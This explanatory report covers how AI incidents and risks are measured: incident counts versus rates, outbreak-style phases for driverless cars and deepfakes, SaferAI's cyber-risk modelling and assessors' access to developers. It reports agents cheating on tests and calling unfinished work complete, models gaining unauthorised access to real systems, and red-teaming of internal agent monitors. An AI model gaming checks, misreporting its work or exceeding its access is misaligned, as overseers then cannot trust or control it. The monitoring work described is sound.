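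The collection cannot show how often agents behave this way. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating in its own capability tests, but included only 18 cases from those tests, chosen as the most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 cases came from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by these counts would penalise Anthropic for publishing more.

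METR found more broadly that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knows of no agent that took egregious action to gain long-term power. A collection of selected cases can support these claims because they are about what kinds of behaviour occur.

To estimate how often a problem occurs, a monitor has to examine a sample of ordinary use, including the sessions where nothing went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public dataset and some from the researchers' own coding agents. It found severe overselling, such as calling unfinished work complete, in 1.8% of sessions. At that rate, a million sessions would include 18,000 with severe overselling, almost none of which would be in the news. The rate may not hold for other users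 or other agents.

### Why a count is not a risk

Three things determine how many incidents a database records:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three factors: the amount of use (the exposure), the number of incidents per use, and the share of incidents that are recorded. Most readers who ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous mean incidents per use, which the database does not measure separately.

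Stanford HAI confirms that the AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. Very different changes in the world would produce that increase:

| Use of AI | Share of incidents reported | Change in underlying incidents | Change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | +55% | +55% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | +55% | −22% |
| Unchanged | Up by half | +4% | +4% |
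| Doubled | Up by half | +4% | −48% |

In the second row, for example, the count rises to 1.55 times its earlier level while use doubles, so the rate per use falls to about 0.78 of what it was. More people get hurt even though each use has become safer. The count matters to a hospital or a fraud office, while the rate matters to someone judging whether safeguards work.

Small improvements at each stage of reporting can together raise the share of incidents reported by half. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If 70% of cases passed each filter, about 12% would get through all six. If 75% passed each one, about 18% would, and the recorded count would rise by 51% with no change in the harm.

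Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, as Stanford HAI notes, so the most recent annual figure is usually the least complete. The mix of incidents changes too, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The total therefore depends far more on deepfakes than on incidents involving biological weapons or loss of control.

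Surveys can give a different picture because they include people who had no incidents. In a survey that Stanford HAI conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers businesses and relies on what they know and admit, so it doesn't contradict the AIID. But it suggests that, at least in businesses, the growth came from repeated incidents at the same organisations.

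Shares of news coverage are harder still to interpret, because a theme's share can fall even when reports about it increase. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share changes. If reports of cyberattacks doubled in a year while all reports tripled, the cyberattack share would fall by a third.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

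Mengesha and colleagues try to separate exposure from danger by starting with a narrow question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using direct measurements if there are any, combinations of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

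A risk gets one of four labels based on the trends in exposure and harm per exposure. It is escalating if harm per exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling, and mitigating if exposure is rising but harm per exposure isn't. It is concentrating if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising, and receding if neither is rising. If the data can't support any of these labels, the risk is unclassifiable.

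Their main example is the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm between US users and chatbots in which the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. They estimate that this happened in 2.4 million of 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of conversations with a bad response rose by about two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%, so the label is "mitigating".

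That result depends heavily on one company's figures. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's rates of undesired answers from its models, about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year, and applied them to every chatbot. They then multiplied these rates by the number of conversations to get the number of bad responses. The fall in harm per conversation is therefore the improvement OpenAI reported, weighted by use. If OpenAI's test conversations were unlike real ones, or other chatbots improved less, the "mitigating" label could be wrong. In the researchers' uncertainty model, that label has a probability of only 59%.

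The exercise is still worth doing because it reveals that dependence, which a bare count of lawsuits would not. It also shows that the method fails for cyberattacks, which could not be classified because attackers don't announce how often they try and failed attacks go unreported. Frontier monitors care most about rare, severe events, and they will usually learn more about these by investigating each case closely than by estimating a rate.

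### Driverless cars, where the true figures are known

Epidemiologists have long worked with late and incomplete reports, and they often describe the stage of an outbreak when they can't give an exact number of cases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply this idea to AI with six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which doesn't prove that none occurred.
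2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue at a lower rate and do less damage.
6. Rare, mitigated: controls work and incidents are few and mild.

Their software corrects the counts for reporting delays, divides them by a measure of exposure and adjusts for media attention. It then looks for points where the pattern changes. Experts who know the technology make the final decision on the phase.

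California requires reports of driverless car collisions, which makes them a good test of what a news-based database like the AIID misses. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had at most four incidents in a month and none in more than half of the months, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting didn't raise the correlation much.

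The software also assigned each month two phases, one from the news-based record and one from the official figures. The two phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance, so the news-based record was almost no help in predicting the phase from the official figures.

Dividing incidents by miles driven accounts for how much the cars were used. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat while the cars drove much further, so the estimated rate per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that wider use, rather than growing danger, explains the incidents. A decline in the rate is plausible, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change.

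Abraham and colleagues then tried reading the AIID reports as an expert would. They left out Teslas, which had human supervisors, and used locations and company names to work out when new fleets arrived. They identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. Two of these three events matched important changes in the official record. The result is encouraging for human judgement, but the test wasn't blind, because the same team had analysed the official figures. The changes they found were also in the number of cars on the road, which are easier to detect than changes in how dangerous each car was.

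The labels need careful interpretation. For February 2025, the automatic method put driverless cars in "rapid expansion", which Abraham and colleagues attribute to growing fleets. But their definition of that phase requires incidents to grow faster than use, so growing fleets alone would not justify the label.

### Deepfakes, where neither reporting nor use is known

People don't have to report deepfakes, and the number of people making them is unknown. Abraham and colleagues had 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They measured use indirectly by counting the "stars" (public bookmarks) that eight open-source deepfake projects had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

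The raw count stayed close to zero until 2022 and jumped in 2023. The adjusted series rose earlier, in March 2022, and stayed up for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues classify deepfakes since then as "endemic, unmitigated". The pattern held when they varied how quickly old stars lost their value, how readily the software detected a change, and where they set the boundaries between phases.

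These checks show that the result doesn't depend on a particular setting, but they don't correct flaws in the data. Stars measure developers' interest in a project and don't count people who use commercial apps. Adjusting for attention is also risky because, if a wave of real frauds makes people search for "deepfake", removing the effect of the searches also removes some of the frauds.

The full six-phase rules classify the period after March 2022 as "endemic, mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level. They did associate a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a large fall, but found no benefit from later national and international measures. They attribute the difference to whether a measure reaches a point of control. Uber could suspend its whole fleet after one of its driverless cars killed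 someone in 2018, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous users have already copied.

Mengesha and colleagues, whose team shares three members with Abraham's, looked at deepfake scams in the same year and judged them unclassifiable. Abraham's verdict covers all deepfake incidents, not only scams, but Mengesha and colleagues also required a believable estimate of how many people scammers had targeted, which they didn't have. That is the safer standard for a public statement about whether the danger is growing. "Endemic" is defensible as a description of the reports, which became common and stayed so.

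Readers rarely keep that distinction in mind. In early 2026 the AIID wrote in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, *The Guardian* ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the claim to a study.

For harms as common as deepfake fraud, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of the public and data from the platforms. A yearly survey could ask a random sample of adults whether anyone had tried to deceive them with a deepfake and whether they had lost money. It would miss people who never realised that the voice or face was fake, but it would give the number of attempts and losses, which news stories can't provide.

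## Linking test scores, threat models and incidents in one estimate

A survey of deepfake fraud measures past losses. A bank can't work out from the survey or from a better AI model's test scores how much larger those losses will be once fraudsters have the model. That requires an estimate of how the new capability changes the number of attacks, how often they succeed and how much each one costs.

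In December 2025 SaferAI, the nonprofit that had scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, published a method for making such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. A threat model sets out the steps of the attack, past incidents show how well attackers did without AI, and benchmark scores help experts judge how much AI changes that. The result is an estimate of yearly losses in money, which readers can compare with other risks and, later, with actual losses.

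### The risk equation

For each kind of attack, the method multiplies four quantities:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, ten criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That gives 200 attempts, ten successes and $10 million of harm a year. The groups then get hold of a capable AI model, and all four quantities rise:

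| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per actor | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $34.6 million | 3.5 |

Together, the four changes more than triple the total harm, though none is dramatic. Murray and colleagues divide the growth among the factors by taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The higher success rate accounts for 38% of the growth, the extra attempts for 33%, and the extra actors and the greater harm per success for just under 15% each. A monitor that tested only how much AI improves the chance of success would therefore miss most of the growth.

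Researchers call the advantage that attackers get from AI "uplift". The cyber study separates three types. Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attempts, which rises from 200 to 360 in the example, a factor of 1.8. Efficacy uplift is the increase in the chance of success, which rises by a factor of 1.6 in the example. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, and it has no simple formula.

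The uncertainties in the four quantities also multiply. Suppose the 90% range for each figure with AI runs from two-thirds to one and a half times the estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the total is about $15 million to $78 million. But the people making the estimates may consistently overrate or underrate AI, which would push all four errors in the same direction and widen the range to about $7 million to $175 million. The lower end of that range is below the $10 million of harm without AI, so it would be unclear whether AI increased or reduced harm.

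### Building a baseline without AI

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues describe each one by its actor, target and type of attack. They grade actors on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that runs from amateur hackers to the top units of the most capable states. Their initial lists allow 560 combinations. They kept those that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to change with AI, and removed near-duplicates, which left nine. In one, a gang of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. This scenario illustrates the rest of the method well.

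In the second step, the researchers split the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They leave out any objective whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. Where an attacker can try several routes, the risk model calculates the chance that at least one works. If two independent routes have a 30% and a 40% chance of working, that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%.

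How finely to split the attack into stages is a matter of judgement. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and a detailed breakdown shows which stage holds attackers back. But real attackers may take a route the breakdown omits, and experts answering the same very narrow question may each picture a different attack.

The next step is to estimate the baseline, the level of harm if attackers get no real help from AI. For the ransomware gang, Murray and colleagues start with roughly 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from larger gangs and carry out the attacks. They assume that 200 of these are teams of about ten and that 80 of the teams attack companies of the right size. About 40% of those, or 32 teams, both steal and encrypt the victim's data, and about ten of the 32 get in through a software vulnerability.

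Each filter in this chain depends on patchy data. For instance, the 40% figure comes from a single source, while other reports found stolen data in 83–96% of ransomware cases. Using 90% instead would roughly double the estimated number of actors and therefore the estimated total harm.

The number of attempts is also hard to establish. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for every person in the business, but it may have included every phishing email or network scan. The researchers wanted to count only serious attempts to break in, and settled on 200 per gang per year.

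The chance of success shows why the stages matter. A gang has a 60% chance of getting into the network, 50% of running its software there, 70% of gaining higher privileges and 65% of spreading to other machines. Each stage is at least as likely to succeed as to fail, yet the chance of completing all four is only 14%, and the remaining stages bring it down to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average, of which $165,000 is ransom (most victims pay nothing) and $650,000 is the cost of recovery. Rounding the harm to $0.8 million, the baseline is:

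10 actors × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The plausible range is wide even before accounting for AI. The researchers estimate that there are between one and 40 such gangs, each making between 75 and 500 attempts.

They also checked the result against independent data. If every affiliate earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, while the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The two totals are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated harm.

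In another check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that at least one reviewer read critically and knew the field well, but it doesn't show that they could judge how a future AI model would help criminals.

### From a benchmark score to a change in harm

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities from which the researchers can infer the factors in the equation. Incident reports could serve as indicators, but too few involve AI, and they describe what attackers did with older models. Controlled studies of people with and without AI help are expensive and go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks that the best models haven't saturated, that specialists respect, and whose tasks can be ranked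 by difficulty.

The estimate uses two of more than 20 cyber benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains real vulnerabilities for which companies paid rewards. Each factor in the equation uses whichever benchmark seems more relevant.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers when there isn't enough data. The experts consider one benchmark task at a time and suppose that it is the hardest task an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They estimate, for example, the chance that a gang with full access to such a model would get into a company's network. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They discuss their answers and reasons as a group before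 each gives final estimates.

The ransomware scenario has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert gives up to 50 sets of numbers per round. To reduce this work, the researchers don't ask about stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own summary of the project, estimates that one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

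Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They only had enough resources for these experts to estimate one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, they used simulated experts, with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five characters such as a malware analyst and a network defender. They also had the model estimate the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the humans'.

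The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting distribution gives the chance that annual harm exceeds, say, $1 billion. Within each run, all the values come from the same expert. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so the result reflects errors in the same direction, as in the wider range of the invented example.

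### What the cyber study found

In the study, "current" AI means the best AI available in October 2025. The researchers also estimated the harm from a hypothetical model that saturates both benchmarks.

| Actor | Target and method | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small firms and regional banks: phishing and altered invoices | Up, by the most of any scenario |
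| One to three criminals | Organisations with valuable data: theft using bought passwords, then extortion | Up |
| One to three criminals | Smaller companies: phishing for passwords to sell | Up |
| About ten professionals | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms: flooding systems with traffic | Up |
| About ten professionals | Smaller companies: ransomware | Up |
| About ten professionals | Large companies: ransomware | Down |
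| Leading state-level team | Regional power utility: sabotage | Up |
| Leading state-level team | Multi-state power utility: sabotage | Up |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons contractor: espionage | Down |

The chance of success rose in seven of the nine scenarios, all except data theft and espionage. The number of attacks grew most in phishing and data theft. Evidence of target uplift was mixed. In the ransomware scenarios, more gangs attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For power utilities, the number of actors grew more for large targets than for small ones, especially at saturation, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large targets. The researchers found no general pattern of AI helping amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

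The two falls are hard to believe, since a state's best hackers can choose not to use a tool that makes them worse. Murray and colleagues trace the falls to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the long upper tail of a range lowers its average, so the expected harm fell partly for a statistical reason. A monitor shouldn't cite these results as evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

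For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' ranges show how much uncertainty builds up by the end:

| | AI of October 2025: low, most likely, high | Both benchmarks saturated: low, most likely, high |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 4, 12, 58 | 5, 18, 64 |
| Attempts per actor | 71, 215, 588 | 72, 250, 712 |
| Chance of success | 0.4%, 1.6%, 15% | 1.3%, 4.4%, 18% |
| Harm per year | $9 million, $103 million, $1.7 billion | $30 million, $196 million, $2.9 billion |

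The low and high figures mark the middle 90% of the simulated results. For the AI of October 2025, the high estimate of annual harm is about 200 times the low one. The most likely figure of $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher, while the baseline of $102 million is a product of best guesses. Their similarity therefore doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

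The nine human experts expected far more uplift in this scenario than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times as much. The two groups' probability estimates differed by no more than 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the numbers of actors and attempts are both 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of 11.

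The human experts also disagreed with one another, again mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware gangs because the main barrier isn't technical. For example, the ransomware operation LockBit asked would-be affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others expected newcomers to skip such operations and use old, freely available ransomware code. Better measurements of AI capabilities wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how criminal markets work.

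Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as they should if they knew they might be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were probably far too confident. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor, regardless of difficulty.

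### How much weight the numbers can bear

A figure such as $102 million looks like a measurement, and a journalist or minister may well quote it without the range. SaferAI replies that vague words are worse, because nobody can check a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. People who make a numerical estimate have to write down assumptions that others can challenge. Such estimates could also support legal limits like those in aviation, where American rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

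SaferAI points to the first big probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, which the US regulator published in 1975 and partly disowned in 1979. The study's numbers were contested, but it correctly identified seemingly minor faults as the main source of danger, and such faults later led to the Three Mile Island accident.

That argument justifies making the estimate but gives only weak support for relying on its totals. Attackers and defenders change their behaviour when somebody publishes an estimate, unlike a reactor's valves. If a regulator set a limit of $1 billion a year for the ransomware scenario, the simulated range would extend above and below it. SaferAI itself advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Comparisons within a scenario seem more useful, such as which stage stops the most attacks and which factor adds the most uncertainty.

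The objection that experts are guessing beyond their experience is harder to answer. Nobody in the study had seen a gang use an AI model that saturates both benchmarks. The discussion round can correct misunderstandings, and averaging can offset individual quirks, but neither helps if the whole group is wrong in the same way. The experts seem to have recognised the limits of their experience, because they gave wider ranges for more capable AI. A monitor should label such estimates as forecasts and repeat the elicitation once attackers have had a comparable AI model for some time.

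The most practical weakness is that the benchmarks match the stages poorly. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, for instance, but the researchers had to link the chance that a victim pays to one of them. They chose Cybench because it includes cryptography, which is at least related to how well a gang encrypts files. They admit that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The method for converting a real AI model's score to the experts' scale is also crude. It assumes that a model that can solve one task can solve all the easier ones. The best agent with published BountyBench results had solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. To place it on the scale, the researchers added these ranks to get 113. Since the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two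 of them.

SaferAI says it is working on better indicators, including simulated networks. A test like Zero Energy would predict the chance of spreading through a well-defended network much better than a set of separate exercises would. Using one would also bring the estimates up to date, because the October 2025 models are far behind those that broke into Zero Energy.

The study also pushes its estimates up by assuming that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI and that defences stay the same while attackers improve. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which a monitor that already tests safeguards could estimate. But the method probably understates rare, enormous losses, because experts give ranges for the average attack and may not think of the worst one.

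### Asking for the total directly

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that the multiplication is worth doing. The commenter thought experts who know what an AI model can do would give a better answer if asked directly for the likely annual damage. The experts could then allow for effects that the equation leaves out, such as a surge in attacks once a method proves profitable or in spending on defence once losses mount. The commenter also argued that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how to combine the answers.

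SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that older research on elicitation favours breaking questions down, and that a single total does not show where the risk comes from. It conceded that its risk models are static and that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the benefit of narrower questions.

Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2025) takes the direct approach. It asked respondents how the risk from worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, would change if AI with a particular worm-related capability became widely available. Under that condition, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small. The forecast is also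 conditional, so a year without such an attack counts against it only if attackers had the capability.

The direct question probably does capture more of what matters, as the commenter argues, but SaferAI is right that the detailed version is easier to correct. A monitor can ask experts for both kinds of estimate in the same session. If their direct estimate is five times the product of their separate answers, either the equation leaves out something important or the experts haven't thought through what their answers imply. SaferAI says it would like to use direct estimates in this way but has lacked the time and money.

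The Forecasting Research Institute takes the direct approach furthest: AI models make the weekly forecasts on its AIRO dashboard without human experts. According to the project page of September 2026, the models forecast AI-related catastrophes, biological and cyber risks, and overall catastrophic risk at several time horizons and levels of severity. SaferAI, by contrast, needs eight weeks to assess one scenario with human experts.

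The institute argues that the best AI models are now almost as accurate as superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, on a test called ForecastBench. That is a good reason to take the forecasts seriously, though it is weaker evidence for forecasts of catastrophes, which have almost no precedents.

SaferAI's comparison with human experts is also a reason for caution. Its simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the humans did and gave lower estimates of quantities. One AI model played all five simulated experts, so AIRO's mix of models may produce more variety. But models trained on much the same text could still share the same mistakes, so agreement among them shouldn't count as several independent opinions.

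AIRO could also show a change in risk when only the forecasters have changed. The institute should therefore run the old and new sets of forecasters side by side for a few weeks whenever it replaces one of the AI models. AIRO seems best suited to signalling that something may have changed. A detailed risk model can then help find out what.

### Correcting the estimate with incidents

SaferAI hasn't yet validated its cyber estimates against incident data, although Murray and colleagues describe how such a test could work. If a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage but consistently collected figures show no rise from year to year, that is strong evidence against the model. The researchers should then review both its estimates and its choice of factors.

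Total damage alone doesn't show which assumption failed, so a monitor should collect data on each factor separately.

| What the records show | What to reopen first |
|---|---|
| Few attackers used a capable AI model | The assumption of unrestricted access, or of attackers' willingness to change their methods |
| Attackers used AI but made no more attempts | The estimate of attempts, which may have overlooked the fear of getting caught |
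| Attempts rose but successes did not | The stage at which attacks failed, and the assumption of constant defences |
| Successes rose but losses did not | The harm per success, including how many victims pay |

Access is the best place to start for the cyber study, because every later factor depends on it. The baseline is also worth rechecking, because if criminals were already using AI in the years it covers, some of the predicted rise happened before the comparison began.

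The incident records used in the test have to match the scenario, so they need to be sorted by the size of the victim and the way the attackers got in. The ransomware baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, from 2,000 attempts with a 6.4% success rate. One source that the cyber study cites counted about 2,500 ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly 10,000 a year at that pace. Even a tenfold rise in this one scenario would increase the worldwide total by only about 12%, which someone looking only at the total could easily miss.

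Ordinary swings in the data can also hide the effect of AI. The security firm Sophos reported that the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. AI could also have had an effect even if losses stay flat. If better defences would otherwise have halved losses, unchanged losses mean that something doubled them. Attackers' tools also change during the measurement period, so Murray and colleagues advise recording the best open-weight and the best closed model available at each date.

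Reporting delay makes a real rise in attacks look smaller. In the invented example, successful attacks rise from ten a year to about 29. Suppose that only a third of the year's attacks have become public when the monitor writes its annual report. The monitor will know of about ten, the same number as in the previous year's record, which is now complete. It may then wrongly conclude that the prediction failed.

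The remedy is to compare what was known about each year after the same amount of time. At the same point a year earlier, the monitor would have known of only about three attacks, so the rise to ten is clear. This comparison requires dated copies of the incident database, because editors keep adding old cases. It also assumes that the delay between attacks and reports stays the same. If journalists have started to report AI-related attacks faster, the comparison will exaggerate the rise, so the monitor should record the date of each attack as well as the date of the first report. Loss estimates take longer to settle than attack counts, because a company may not know its recovery costs for months.

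Waiting for incidents hardly tests an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 10%. The first expects a year without a disaster with 99% probability, and the second with 90%. After such a year, someone who had considered the two experts equally likely to be right would still give the second a 48% chance of being right. Governments have to prepare for such events despite this uncertainty. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Governments could use the resulting figure for planning, though no incident record could confirm it before a disaster happened.

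Common crimes allow a much better test, provided that forecasters register their predictions in advance. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that gangs will make substantially more attempts to both steal and encrypt data once AI saturates BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. They also want to register predictions before controlled studies that compare people's performance with and without AI, which would avoid most of the noise in crime statistics. To find out whether a single stage of real attacks has started to succeed more often, they suggest looking to threat intelligence firms and to large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which see enough attacks to notice the change.

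## Obtaining access to what companies do not publish

Large technology companies see many attacks that never reach a public database, and AI developers know things about their own models that no outside test can reveal. An assessor has to get that information from the developer, usually on terms the developer helps to write.

### What only the developer can see

Developers have models that nobody else can use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal OpenAI environment, so nobody could have observed them by testing OpenAI's public products. METR had already argued in a January 2025 essay, included in its *Updates*, that models can be dangerous before they are released and that testing them just before release is not enough.

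Developers can also read a model's full written reasoning. Customers often get only a summary, which makes it harder to tell a deliberate violation from a misunderstanding.

Safeguards can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. If a filter fails on only some traffic, an outside tester whose requests take another route will still get normal refusals.

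Even companies can struggle to find incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January 2026, and the company discovered it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe. An outsider could not have run that search, but Anthropic would have taken longer to find the fourth case if METR had not asked for transcripts.

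### Levels of access

Through a public interface, an assessor can prove that a model can do something but can rarely prove that it can't. Early access to an unreleased model doesn't remove this problem. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find the upper limit of its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not find that limit. A little extra information from Anthropic supported the view that the model was roughly on trend. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to answer confidently.

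| Access | What an assessor can conclude | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public product or interface | The model can do at least this much, and these attacks get past its safeguards | Internal models, raw reasoning and internal use |
| Early access to one model, with some background | Whether the model is roughly on trend | Often, a firm upper limit on capability |
| The company's confidential risk report | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion | Whether that evidence is complete |
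| Internal models, raw reasoning and answers to questions | How much risk the company's own use of AI creates | Problems that the assessor didn't know to ask about |
| Work inside the company | Whether safeguards and decisions work as the company describes | Whatever the company still restricts |

Assessors can achieve more by reading documents than the table may suggest. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. An assessor can find such a weakness without working at the company, but only if they know how the company ran the survey.

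Testing a safeguard in operation requires much closer access. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents, and in October 2026 METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions and talk to employees directly, but that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

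The levels of access don't follow a strict order, because an assessor may interview staff at length and still have only limited use of an unreleased model. A published assessment should therefore list what the assessor saw, since a label such as "deep access" gives readers very little information.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In late 2025, METR planned to assess AI companies one by one and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. It aimed to judge regularly whether frontier developers together posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control (METR, 2025). The first attempt was its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

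Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

METR assessed companies instead of individual releases because it was interested in the AI agents that developers use internally. A company may run several such agents at once, and how closely it monitors them matters as much as what any one model can do. METR can also repeat these assessments at regular intervals, whether or not a company has just released something.

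The analysis borrows three terms from criminal investigation:

- Means: which harmful actions the agents could carry out.
- Motive: whether they might attempt such actions.
- Opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

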